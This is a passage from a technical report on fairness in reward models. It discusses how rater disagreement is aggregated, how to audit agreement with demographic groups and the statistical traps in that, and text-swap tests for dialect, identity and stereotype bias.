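Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters carries information about safety, which majority vote and consensus suppress. Keeping every rating also provides about three times as many labels, but that can't fully explain the results, because averaging clearly beat majority vote even though both give one label per item. The number of labels could easily explain the poor result for consensus, however, because only around 15 percent of items had full agreement, which leaves roughly 260 examples.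 A fairer test would train on the same number of labels under every rule.

The team's explanation also doesn't easily account for averaging's success. If three people rate an answer 1, 2 and 5, the average rounds to 3, which hides the disagreement and matches nobody's rating. A simpler interpretation is that an average is a more precise measurement than one person's rating. Majority vote may have done badly because there was often no majority. With five possible ratings and about three raters, everyone can easily choose differently, and according to the extended version, the team broke ties at random. In those cases majority vote is the same as picking one rater at random, which would explain why those two rules did almost equally well. When three raters choose between two replies, there is always a majority, so the result may not apply to ordinary preference pairs.

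The team's test of rating scales fits the simpler interpretation. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, by 0.225 with a three-point version, and by 0.198 when the team reduced the ratings to "agree" or "disagree" and dropped the neutral ones. Finer ratings seem to help even when nobody merges them.

The outcome measure limits all of these results. Two experts checked the AI judge on 50 answers and agreed with it 85 percent of the time, which is reasonable, but the judge could still have its own biases. More importantly, lower toxicity isn't the same as fairer treatment of a group. For example, a reply that politely tells the woman in the meeting example to lighten up could get a very low toxicity score. The team did not ask women, or anyone else, whether they preferred the resulting models.

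### Merging different questions

Developers also merge ratings of different qualities. HH-RLHF, a public dataset used in one of Rufus-Air's training stages, combines comparisons of which answer is more helpful with comparisons of which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, then tested them with prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher 4 percent of the time, the one trained on helpfulness 52 percent, and the combined one 25 percent. When the two parts are combined, an answer's helpfulness can outweigh its harm.

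Ali and colleagues saw a similar drawback. Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, while training on both toxicity and emotional awareness ratings reduced it by 0.159. Raters had also called about a fifth of the emotionally aware answers toxic, so the two sets of labels sometimes conflicted.

Raters can also understand the same question differently without anyone noticing. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Two raters who fully agree about harassment might then disagree about the joking reply, one because it contains no advice and the other because it seems warm. No merging rule can fix this, so the developer has to ask about support and advice separately and store the question with each rating.

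### Do reward models learn the split?

Keeping every rating should in theory produce a smaller gap for contested pairs than for agreed ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual ratings behind two datasets previously public only in merged form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Leaving aside cases where everyone's preference was slight, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

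The team trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every rating, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice, the average probability of the favoured answer was 79 percent with majority labels and 67 percent with every rating. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, it was 66 percent with majority labels and 58 percent with every rating. Keeping every rating therefore made the reward model less confident in general, as expected from the arithmetic for groups M and W.

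But keeping every rating in the training data did not make the reward models good at recognising contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that their models still favoured one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones. In the worked example, the reward model was trained on many pairs with the same 64–36 split. A real reward model has to predict from the text of a new pair whether people will disagree about it, and training it to give each answer a single score does little to teach it this.

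With single scores, a slight preference that everyone shares and a strong preference that divides people can also both produce a gap of 0.58. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer, where a wide range is a sign of hidden context. The method needs only ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them, so developers can use it on old datasets.

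On the same trick prompts, the better of their two versions preferred the harmful answer 13 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the standard combined model. It did so only when the team judged each answer by the very bottom of its range, which penalizes answers that some people might strongly reject. When the team used the middle of the range, the rate was 32 percent, worse than the standard model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68 to 66 percent.

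This approach could help with the joking reply, which most raters like and some strongly reject. It could also count against the objecting reply if a few raters find it unbearably preachy. A wide range doesn't show which group objects, or whether it only reflects raters changing their minds. If the developer knows the raters' groups, it is much more useful to store the split within each group. Unlike "64 percent", "75 percent of M and 20 percent of W" shows who disagrees.

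### Using disagreement as a margin

Another option is to keep one label per pair but tell the reward model how far apart the two scores should be. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, do this with a margin m, which is 0 when raters are evenly divided and 1 when they all agree. If s is the share who prefer A, then

m = |s − 0.5| / 0.5

and the loss for each pair is

−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser) − m))))

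The winner now has to lead by an extra m points for the same loss. For groups M and W, the margin is 0.14 / 0.5, or 0.28.

The margin can only raise the gaps, because it can't be negative, although the team's name for the method, "regularization", suggests that it shrinks them. If the developer keeps every rating and adds a margin of 0.28, the best-fitting gap for the 64–36 pair rises from 0.58 to 0.66. For a 90–10 pair, the margin is 0.8 and the gap rises from 2.20 to 2.91. Contested pairs therefore count for less relative to agreed ones, but the assistant still leans further towards A than it would without the margin, unless the developer strengthens the penalty to compensate.

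Padmakumar and colleagues didn't have several human ratings per pair, so they asked Llama 3 70B, a language model, to judge each training pair ten times and computed the margin from its answers. To test the reward model, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with more than one good answer and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer.

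These gains are modest, and the results for individual datasets are unreliable because each contributed only 25 pairs. The correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.66 on PRISM but fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on another dataset. The comparison is also weak because it uses three people's guesses about the public's preferences, not the public's actual preferences. If all three underestimate how many people object to a joke about harassment, a reward model that makes the same mistake will look accurate.

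The AI judgements may be a bigger problem for group bias. Asking one language model the same question ten times measures how much its own answers vary, which may have little to do with how much groups of people disagree. The team acknowledges that the evidence on this is mixed. The formula also doesn't depend on which reply the AI judge prefers. If a human rater chose the joking reply and the AI judge chose the objection all ten times, the margin is 1, and training favours the joking reply as strongly as possible.

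A developer who already has several human ratings per pair has little reason to take the risks of estimating disagreement from AI judgements, since the split among the human ratings contains the same information and also records which reply people preferred. If AI judgements are the only option, the developer should at least set the margin to zero for pairs where they contradict the human label, and send those pairs to more human raters.

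## Auditing a reward model by its agreement with each group

Even when a developer keeps every rating, the reward model can match one group's preferences more closely than another's. An auditor can check this by comparing the model's scores with choices that raters from known groups have already made. The check doesn't require the training data, so it also works on a reward model that someone else trained.

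### The procedure

The auditor starts with preference pairs from raters whose groups are on record. These raters should not have contributed to the reward model's training data, because accuracy tends to be higher on familiar raters. For InstructGPT, the difference was almost three points. The reward model scores both answers in each pair, and it agrees with the rater if the answer that the rater preferred gets the higher score. The agreement rate of group g is

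α(g) = pairs from g that the reward model orders as the rater did / all pairs from g

and the agreement disparity is the largest difference between any two groups:

Δ = highest α(g) − lowest α(g)

If raters scored answers instead of choosing between two, K answers to one prompt yield K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield six. The auditor should drop pairs in which the rater gave both answers the same score.

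Suppose the reward model agrees with one group on 680 of 1,000 pairs and with another on 620 of 1,000. The disparity is 6 points. To see whether chance could explain it, auditors often use Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if both groups had the overall rate of 65 percent:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum covers the agreements and disagreements in both groups. Here it is 7.9. If the pairs are independent, chance alone would produce a sum at least this large about five times in 1,000.

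A small disparity doesn't make a reward model good. A model that scores answers at random agrees with every group half the time, so its disparity is zero. A model that has learned a prejudice common to all the groups, such as taking the harassment of a woman less seriously when she wears a headscarf, can also have a disparity of zero.

Disagreement within a group can also lower its agreement rate, even if the model isn't biased against the group. If members split 50–50 on a pair, a model that gives each answer a single score can agree with at most half of them. When several members have judged each pair, the auditor can calculate the highest possible agreement rate, which a model would reach by always picking the group's more popular answer.

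The mix of topics matters even more for harassment. In the earlier example, 75 percent of group M but only 20 percent of group W preferred the joking reply, so a reward model that also prefers it agrees with M 55 points more often than with W. If such pairs make up 2 percent of the test set and the model agrees equally with both groups on the rest, the overall gap is only 1.1 points, so an auditor who wants to measure the gap on harassment has to test on pairs about harassment.

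When participants choose their own topics, as they did in PRISM, a reward model's agreement can also differ between groups because some topics produce more closely matched pairs of responses than others. One definition in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) allows for this by requiring the chance of a correct ranking to be the same for every group once certain permitted attributes are held fixed. If topic is the permitted attribute, the auditor compares groups within each topic.

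### Nine reward models on PRISM

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, ran this kind of audit on nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used the scores PRISM's paid participants had given chatbots' replies, and split the participants by nine attributes. Across the models, the disparity ranged from 7.8 to 16.1 points for religion and from 0.8 to 5.6 points for gender.

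The gender gaps were small even though gender was the attribute most clearly linked to how much participants said they valued safety in a chatbot. People who differ in what they say they value can apparently still prefer mostly the same replies, at least on the ordinary mix of topics in PRISM. The audit doesn't show whether reward models agree less with people who have been harassed, since PRISM's standard questions did not cover experience of harassment.

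Two of the reward models, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7b, started from the same language model but were trained on different preference data. RM-Mistral-7B had larger disparities for six of the nine attributes, including religion (14.9 points against 9.9) and location (8.1 against 5.1). Eurus-RM-7b had larger disparities for gender, education and marital status. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice of preference data affects fairness.

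That is plausible, but the two GRM models in the results learned from the same preference dataset and started from different language models, and their disparities also differed. They were 7.8 and 12.7 points for religion, and 4.6 and 1.1 for gender. So reward models trained on the same data differed about as much as reward models that started from the same language model. Some of both differences may be noise.

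### Small groups make large gaps

If a group's true agreement rate is α and the auditor has n independent pairs from it, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(α × (1 − α) / n)

At 65 percent agreement, 100 pairs give a margin of about 9 points either way, and 5,000 pairs give about 1.3.

Errors in the groups' rates push the disparity up, even though each rate is as likely to be too high as too low, because the disparity always compares the two most extreme groups. Suppose the true rate is 65 percent in every group, so there is no real disparity, and each group has 100 pairs. The expected disparity is still about 5 points with two groups, 11 with five and 15 with ten. With 5,000 pairs per group, it would be only about 2 points for ten groups.

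Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward error in all six common summaries of group differences that they examined. They recommend using the variance between groups because it is easy to correct:

corrected variance = variance of the groups' rates − average squared standard error

If four groups have agreement rates of 66, 65, 64 and 61 percent, with standard errors of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 4 points, the largest gap is 5 points. The ordinary standard deviation between groups is 2.2 points, but correcting for sampling error reduces it to 0.5, because the group with the outlying rate also has the least data. In an example from Lum and colleagues, a model predicted which Americans had high incomes. Its ability to identify high earners seemed to differ significantly by race and by age before the correction, but not after it.

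Comparing religious groups in PRISM is close to the worst case for a largest-gap measure. The ten groups include 3 Sikhs, 5 Hindus, 6 followers of folk religions, 10 Buddhists and 711 non-religious people. The three Sikhs supplied only about 137 pairs.

The table compares the disparities that Li and colleagues found with those that chance would produce. The last column is an estimate that assumes that every group has a true agreement rate of 65 percent, that pairs are independent, and that participants scored either two or four replies at a time.

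| Attribute | Smallest group | Disparity across the nine models | Average | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Sikh, 3 people | 7.8 to 16.1 | 11.6 | 7 |
| English proficiency | Basic, 5 people | 4.2 to 11.1 | 7.7 | 3 |
| Location | Middle East, 43 people | 2.7 to 8.1 | 5.9 | 2 |
| Ethnicity | Indigenous, 8 people | 3.5 to 8.4 | 5.8 | 4 |
| Education | Some primary school, 3 people | 2.5 to 6.0 | 4.4 | 5 |
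| Gender | Non-binary, 20 people | 0.8 to 5.6 | 2.5 | 1 |

Even if religion made no difference, more than half of the average religion gap would be expected by chance. Chance alone could explain the education gaps. The disparity across locations is much smaller than the one across religions, but it is better evidence of a real difference because even the smallest location group has dozens of people.

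Li and colleagues ran chi-squared tests, which take group sizes into account, and the results show that the size of a disparity doesn't establish by itself whether it is statistically significant. Eurus-RM-7b and RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same religion gap, 9.9 and 10.1 points, but the first was highly significant (p = 0.0001) and the second was not significant (p = 0.22).

### Pairs from one person are not independent

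Chi-squared tests and the estimates in the table treat every pair as independent. But a typical PRISM participant supplied about 45 pairs, and someone with unusual taste will disagree with the reward model on many of them. Pairs from the same prompt also share replies. Four replies make six pairs, so if a rater misjudges one reply, the three pairs that include it may change.

The formula from the section on measuring group differences also applies here. If agreement has a correlation of 0.04 within each person, 45 pairs from one person carry about as much information as 16 independent pairs, and the gaps expected by chance grow by a factor of about 1.7. The expected religion gap then rises from 7 points to nearly 12, which is as large as the observed average. The expected location gap rises only to about 4, still below the observed 5.9.

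The true correlation is unknown. A value of 0.04 may be too high, because it would also imply education gaps of about 8 points, and Li and colleagues found gaps of no more than 6. But this is weak evidence, because the education figure depends heavily on three people. The results from the nine reward models are also not independent confirmations, because all nine models were compared with the same three Sikhs.

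The religion figures probably contain some real difference, but the 16.1 points shouldn't be read as the disadvantage of any religious group. The auditor can test the disparity better by shuffling the group labels among raters, keeping each person's pairs together, and recalculating it. Several thousand shuffles show how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. This accounts for small groups, the number of groups and repeated judgements by the same person. To estimate the range around each group's rate, the auditor should also resample whole raters instead of single pairs.

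To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between agreement rates of 65 and 60 percent, an auditor needs about 1,470 independent pairs from each group. With 45 pairs per person and a within-person correlation of 0.04, that means about 90 people per group. Among PRISM's religious groups, only Christians and the non-religious are that large. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups can further marginalize people who are already marginalized. It is better to publish these groups' rates with confidence intervals and recruit more people from them.

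### Asking GPT-4o to write as a member of each group

In their second test, Li and colleagues checked whether reward models favour the views of some groups. They told GPT-4o to imagine that it belonged to a particular group and to answer controversial questions, such as whether to legalize internet gambling, in at most 50 words. A reward model then scored the answers, and the team compared the average score for each group.

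Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.33, compared with −7.08 for a Muslim and −7.23 for a Buddhist. Answers written as a non-binary person averaged −6.02, compared with −5.47 for a woman and −5.57 for a man. Among the locations, answers written as someone from the United States scored highest, at −5.30, and those written as someone from Latin America or the Caribbean scored lowest, at −6.10.

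A weakness of this test is that no Buddhists took part. When answering a question about gambling as a Buddhist, GPT-4o may have written about compassion instead, and the reward model may have given the answer a low score for being off topic. The test would then be measuring GPT-4o's stereotype of Buddhists, or just how it writes when it plays a role. Orlikowski and colleagues also found that demographic details barely helped a language model predict real people's ratings, which is another reason to doubt the test.

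Role-playing seems to affect the scores a lot. Answers written as a Christian averaged −6.94, while answers written as a native English speaker averaged −5.08, even though many native English speakers are Christians. This difference of 1.9 points is twice the largest difference between any two religions, assuming the questions and the reward model were the same throughout, as seems to be the case. Even the "non-religious" answers scored well below the native speaker's, so mentioning religion at all seems to lower the score more than the choice of religion does.

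An auditor could check this by asking members of each group whether the generated answers represent them, or by having them write their own. Until someone does this, the test is little more than a reason to look further. Whether the answers are representative also matters for repairs, because Li and colleagues train their repair method, FaRM, on answers generated in this way.

They also scored real statements on civic topics from several countries. Italian statements averaged 2.24, Canadian ones 0.70 and Australian ones 0.65. The team sees this as support for its finding that reward models have geographic preferences. But the statements differed in content as well as origin. Canada's low score also fits poorly with the GPT-4o test, where Northern America did well.

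Average rewards are even harder to interpret when the groups have different prompts. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) treated eight academic fields as social groups and used eight reward models to score 2,000 published abstracts from each field. Every model's average reward differed significantly between fields. The motive for this design is sensible because real groups ask different questions. But only reward gaps between answers to the same prompt affect training, so a lower average for economists need not harm them.

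Song and colleagues also divide the largest gap by the model's average reward, which makes the result depend on an arbitrary zero point. This probably explains how their figures can range from 10 percent for one model to 263 percent for another. Agreement rates avoid both problems because they depend only on which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher.

### Comparing rewards with opinion surveys

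Elle measured something different, namely whether reward models favour the opinions that a group holds. The main test used 493 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center, with responses from 60 overlapping groups. Each of seven open reward models scored every possible answer to a question. Elle turned the scores into shares with the softmax function:

share of answer c = exp(r(c)) / sum of exp(r) over all the answers

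Suppose a question has three ordered answers, "very serious", "somewhat serious" and "not serious", and a reward model gives them rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A softmax converts these rewards to shares of 67, 24 and 9 percent. Suppose also that 50, 30 and 20 percent of a group's members chose these answers. The distance between the two sets of shares is how far one would have to move along the scale to match the other. Dividing this distance by the largest possible distance and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.86.

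Elle ranked the groups by this score for each reward model, and the rankings were largely similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), and weak for ethnicity (0.30). For gender it was 0.43, which, with only two groups, means that the same group ranked higher for six of the seven models. The top-ranked groups included people with incomes below $30,000, people from the South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

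This differs from the result of Li and colleagues, whose GPT-4o test favoured non-religious, White and North American perspectives, but the two studies have no reward models in common and compare different people. Elle's main test compares Americans with one another, while PRISM's participants come from many countries and were not grouped by income. The tasks also differ. A low-income Southerner and a Californian professor may disagree about immigration but prefer the same chatbot reply to a question about a tax form. Groups favoured in one study therefore cannot be assumed to be favoured in the other.

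Elle's ranking may also be partly a product of the method. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, surveyed 43 language models and randomized the order of the answer choices. The models' answers were spread almost evenly across the choices, whatever the question, so they seemed to represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. In the Pew surveys, these were people with low incomes among the income groups and moderates among the ideological groups.

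This fits Elle's results well, since the same kinds of people ranked highest and people with extreme views ranked near the bottom. The softmax step makes it a real possibility for reward models too. If the rewards in the example were 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the order of the answers would be the same, but the shares would be nearly equal and the alignment score would rise to 0.88. Differences in reward scale could also help explain why the choice of model affected alignment more than the choice of group did.

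Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test reward models, so this remains a hypothesis. One simple check is to add an imaginary reward model that gives every answer the same score. If the groups rank in much the same order by agreement with it as with the real models, the ranking is weak evidence of whose opinions reward models have learned.

### Stereotypes, and prompts that don't remove them

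Elle also used two tests with labelled answers. One is BBQ, which asks, for example, whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb. In some versions the text gives no evidence, so the right answer is "unknown". In others the Christian confesses. One reward model, Beaver, never gave "unknown" the highest score, while Pythia-1B strongly favoured it. In the other test, StereoSet, UltraRM preferred stereotyped sentences for every kind of group. Beaver and two other models scored stereotypes, anti-stereotypes and irrelevant nonsense about equally, which looks more like weak language ability than fairness.

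Newer reward models have a more definite pattern. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models and examined five in detail. Leading models tended to prefer the anti-stereotypical sentence for race and religion but the stereotypical one for gender and profession. These tendencies can cancel out, so a model that favours gender stereotypes may still have an overall bias score near zero. Across 24 models, a higher score on a standard benchmark went with fewer racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56) but, if anything, more gender stereotypes (−0.37).

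Their work also shows that the wording of a test can easily mislead an auditor. One reward model picked the morally acceptable action in only 39 percent of pairs when the prompt was a fixed general question, but in 99.6 percent when the prompt gave a clear instruction.

Elle then tried to make the reward models reflect particular groups by adding a description to the prompt. One version gave a short biography, another told the model to answer as if it were, for example, female, and the third included a survey question with the answer filled in. None reliably moved the rewards towards the group's real opinions, and most models did better with no description. On StereoSet, the descriptions often made Beaver and LLM-Blender more likely to reward stereotypes, while the DeBERTa model usually improved.

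Elle's results give no evidence that adding a description such as "the user is a woman who has been harassed" would be enough to serve that group. These reward models dated from 2023, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. A developer who wants to use this approach should measure the model's agreement with the group's real raters before and after adding the description.

### What an audit report should state

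A single disparity figure leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. A useful report would state:

- the reward model's exact version, the prompt format, and whether any of the raters or pairs also appeared in its training data
- who wrote the answers and who judged them, and in particular whether a language model played the part of any group
- the number of people and the number of pairs in each group, including groups too small for a firm conclusion
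- each group's agreement rate, with a range from resampling whole raters, and its ceiling where several members judged the same pairs
- the largest gap, and how often shuffling the raters between groups produced one at least as large
- the results for each topic, with harassment separate from everything else
- how many comparisons the auditor ran, since nine models and nine attributes make 81 tests, and about four would be significant at the 5 percent level by luck

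With invented numbers, an entry for harassment might then read: "The reward model agreed with the 95 raters who have been harassed on 54 percent (range 51 to 57) of their 1,800 pairs, and with the 310 other raters on 66 percent (64 to 68) of their 5,900 pairs. None of 10,000 shuffles produced a gap of 12 points."

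## Auditing a reward model by altering the text, and tracing the bias to its source

In a text-swap test, the auditor prepares two versions of a text that differ only in dialect or in someone's identity, and checks whether the reward changes. The test can detect a prejudice that all groups of raters share, such as taking harassment less seriously when the woman wears a headscarf. An agreement audit would miss such a prejudice. The text-swap test doesn't need raters from each group, so it also works for groups too small for an agreement audit.

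Let x be the prompt about the colleague's remark and x′ the same prompt with a headscarf added. Reply A jokes along and reply B objects. Since only the gap between their rewards matters, the auditor should calculate

shift = [r(x′, A) − r(x′, B)] − [r(x, A) − r(x, B)]

Suppose A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.4 for the original prompt, while A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6 for the prompt with the headscarf. Both rewards fell, but A went from 0.4 behind to 0.2 ahead, a shift of 0.6 towards the joke. A shift of zero is not enough for a reward model to pass, because the model could prefer the joke by the same margin whoever the target is.

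The auditor also has to decide beforehand where identity should make no difference, because it sometimes should. A good reply to a woman in a headscarf, for example, might mention rules against religious harassment. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and had an AI model sort them under rules they developed with domain experts. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, both versions should get equivalent answers. In 379 pairs, identity changes what a correct answer contains, and in the other 466, either approach is acceptable.

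### Changing the dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and pronunciation. They compared AAL with White Mainstream English, their term for what is often called standard American English.

The team took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a common test of reward models in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. Software then rewrote the prompts and answers in AAL, using ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

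All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often when the text was in AAL. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In the PIN example, one reward model ranked a refusal above a response that gave out a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but reversed that ranking when the text was in AAL.

The team also compared each answer with its translation. Every reward model scored mainstream English higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs with human translations, mostly tweets, only six models scored mainstream English significantly higher. Nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference.

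The automatic translations may partly explain this difference. AAL-speaking students rated social media posts rewritten with the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. The reward models may therefore have been penalizing awkward writing as well as dialect. The test on human-written text also has a weakness, since tweets without prompts look little like chatbot answers. A useful control would add the same number of misspellings and dropped words in a way that matches no dialect. If accuracy fell just as far, the reward models would have a general problem with unusual text, which would still harm AAL speakers but need a different fix.

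*The Dialect Tax* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that reward models simply penalize dialect. It reports scores from ten reward models for single words and word fragments from five dialects, including AAL, Appalachian English and Indian English. With one exception, the reward models scored items found only in the dialect higher than those found only in standard American English. Scores for isolated words are a poor guide to how a model scores whole sentences, but the result suggests that any penalty comes more from grammar, spelling or context than from vocabulary.

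Mire and colleagues' last test compares two answers to the same prompt, which makes it the closest of their tests to what happens in training. When the prompt was in AAL, every reward model preferred the original answer in mainstream English to the one in AAL, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. The preference was only slightly stronger when the prompt was in mainstream English. Training with these reward models would therefore push an assistant to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English.

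Many AAL speakers may not mind this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Lower accuracy is harder to defend, because it means the reward model is worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

### Adding an identity to the answer

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), Kumar, He and colleagues put short statements such as "I am a woman." in front of answers. (This is not the Kumar who led the toxicity survey.) The team trained reward models on HH-RLHF and SHP. SHP is a dataset of Reddit comments in which the comment with more upvotes counts as preferred, so its labels are in effect ratings from live users.

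They used two measures. The win rate is how often an answer with one statement beats the same answer with another statement, or with none. An unbiased model should have a win rate of 50 percent. The accuracy deviation is

accuracy deviation = accuracy with the statements added − accuracy without them

The team's main example is a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on comments from a legal advice forum. An answer that began "I am a woman." scored higher than the same answer without the statement 98.8 percent of the time, and higher than the same answer with "I am a man." 90 percent of the time. Answers with "I am black." scored higher than those with "I am white." in 79 percent of comparisons.

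These high win rates don't measure the size of the bonus, because even a tiny bonus decides every comparison between otherwise identical answers. The accuracy deviation is more informative. The reward model normally picked the better answer 79 percent of the time. When only the worse answer began with "I am a woman.", accuracy fell by 18 points, so the bonus outweighed the difference in quality in roughly a fifth of the pairs. When the better answer began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman.", accuracy fell by 9 points.

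The direction of the bias depended on the dataset. Reward models trained on Reddit comments scored women above men and tended to score Black writers above white ones. Those trained on HH-RLHF, where a language model wrote the answers, gave the highest scores to answers that didn't state the writer's identity, and tended to score white writers above Black ones. It is odd for a chatbot to announce its race, so a penalty for any such statement is reasonable there, but that doesn't explain why the penalty was larger for "I am black."

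The identity in this test belongs to whoever is answering, so the test doesn't show how a reward model treats a user who mentions being a woman, or a woman who is being harassed. An auditor concerned with harassment should put the identity in the prompt.

The input format may also have made the bias look larger. Kumar and colleagues gave the reward model both answers in one input, whereas a standard reward model scores each answer separately. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more bias when a model compares texts than when it rates them one at a time. That finding comes from language models judging tweets, not from reward models, but it is a reason to test a reward model in the format that training will use.

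### Adding an identity to the prompt, and what cancels

Demir and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the prompt. They used the pairs of prompts where identity should not matter and had a language model write 16 answers to each version. They discarded answers containing words for race or gender that would need swapping. Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model, then scored each remaining answer under both versions of its prompt.

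The reward model scored identical answers higher when the prompt named a white or male person. The average difference was 0.243 for race and 0.236 for gender. The white version scored higher in 69 percent of the race comparisons, and the male version scored higher in 74 percent of the gender comparisons.

Most of this difference has no effect on training, so it doesn't by itself show that training will serve white men better. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the assistant writes several answers to one prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer to the white version gets an extra 0.24, the average also rises by 0.24, and each answer's score relative to the average stays the same.

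A bonus that only some answers get will not cancel. To look for one, the team grouped the answers by the prompt version the language model had answered. Suppose the white version adds a constant bonus c to every answer, and each answer also gets a tailoring bonus t when the reward model scores it under the prompt it was written for. Moving an answer from the Black version to the white version then changes its reward by c + t if it was written for the white version, and by c − t if it was written for the Black version. Half the sum of these two changes is c, and half the first minus the second is t.

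| | Gain for answers written for the white or male version | Gain for answers written for the Black or female version | Constant bonus c (cancels) | Tailoring bonus t (does not cancel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Gender | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Training can amplify even a small tailoring bonus. When the user in the prompt changes from female to male, the reward gap between an answer written for a man and one written for a woman moves by 0.379 − 0.088, or 0.29, in favour of the man's answer. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the ideal solution would make the odds of choosing that answer about 18 times as high for a man as for a woman, even if the starting model treated them alike. For race, the odds would differ by a factor of about 6. These figures are averages over prompts to which the user's identity was supposed to be irrelevant.

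Demir and colleagues then used this kind of reward to train a small model that had already been fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts with no demographic information. After 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, its answers were more helpful, but its yes-or-no decisions about people differed more by race and gender. AI judges also rated it worse at keeping its advice, tone and assumptions about ability the same for everyone, and at not commenting on identity unprompted.

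The judging is a weak point because each judge was given only one answer at a time and had to estimate how it would rate the same answer with the identity swapped. But the rewards changed in the same direction. At the start of training, answers written for one group scored about as well under that group's prompt as answers written for the other group. After training, the answers written for the group in the prompt scored clearly higher, which is what a bonus for tailoring should produce.

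The team's best remedy compares answers written for women with answers written for men under the same prompt, and adjusts the training rewards to close the gap between the two sets. For a female prompt, it first changes "he" to "she" in the answers written for a man. The constant bonus cancels out because both sets have the same prompt. The remedy slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it.

### When tests of the same bias disagree

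Auditors often use ready-made tests instead of writing their own swaps. Ghazaryan and Dönmez benchmarked 27 reward models and found that leading models avoid racial stereotypes more than gender stereotypes. They also compared two tests of gender bias. StereoSet measures whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. WinoGender is a text-swap test that uses sentences about people's jobs that differ only in a pronoun.

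The reward model ArmoRM-8B was almost neutral on WinoGender, where it chose the female version in 51 percent of pairs. On StereoSet it chose the gender stereotype in about two-thirds of pairs, the highest share among the five models the researchers studied closely. Of the 16 models in the benchmark built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes on StereoSet, and none preferred the opposite. On WinoGender, six of the 16 leaned male, four leaned female and six had no clear preference.

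The tests can disagree because they measure different things. A reward model that prefers "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers follows stereotypes, but its WinoGender average could be near zero because the opposite preferences cancel out. A model that prefers "she" for every job would look biased on WinoGender without following any stereotype. An auditor should therefore report the shift for each job, or for each kind of harassment, as well as the average.

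The results also depend on the instructions in the prompt. Explicitly telling the reward models to complete the sentence changed between 9 and 32 percent of their WinoGender choices. For Skywork-8B, it reduced the share of pairs in which the male version won from 73 to 61 percent. The way the auditor signals identity can change the results too. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares four types of cue for race and finds that they are not interchangeable. The paper studied language models, but a careful auditor of a reward model would also try several cues before generalizing about a group.

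A reward model can pass a stereotype test by ignoring the context. InternLM2-7B was the best of the five models at avoiding stereotypes overall, but it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a coherent stereotyped one in 56 percent of pairs. The other four chose the coherent sentence at least 87 percent of the time. When explicitly instructed to continue the text, InternLM2-7B preferred the irrelevant sentence in only 13 percent of pairs, but it began to lean towards stereotypes.

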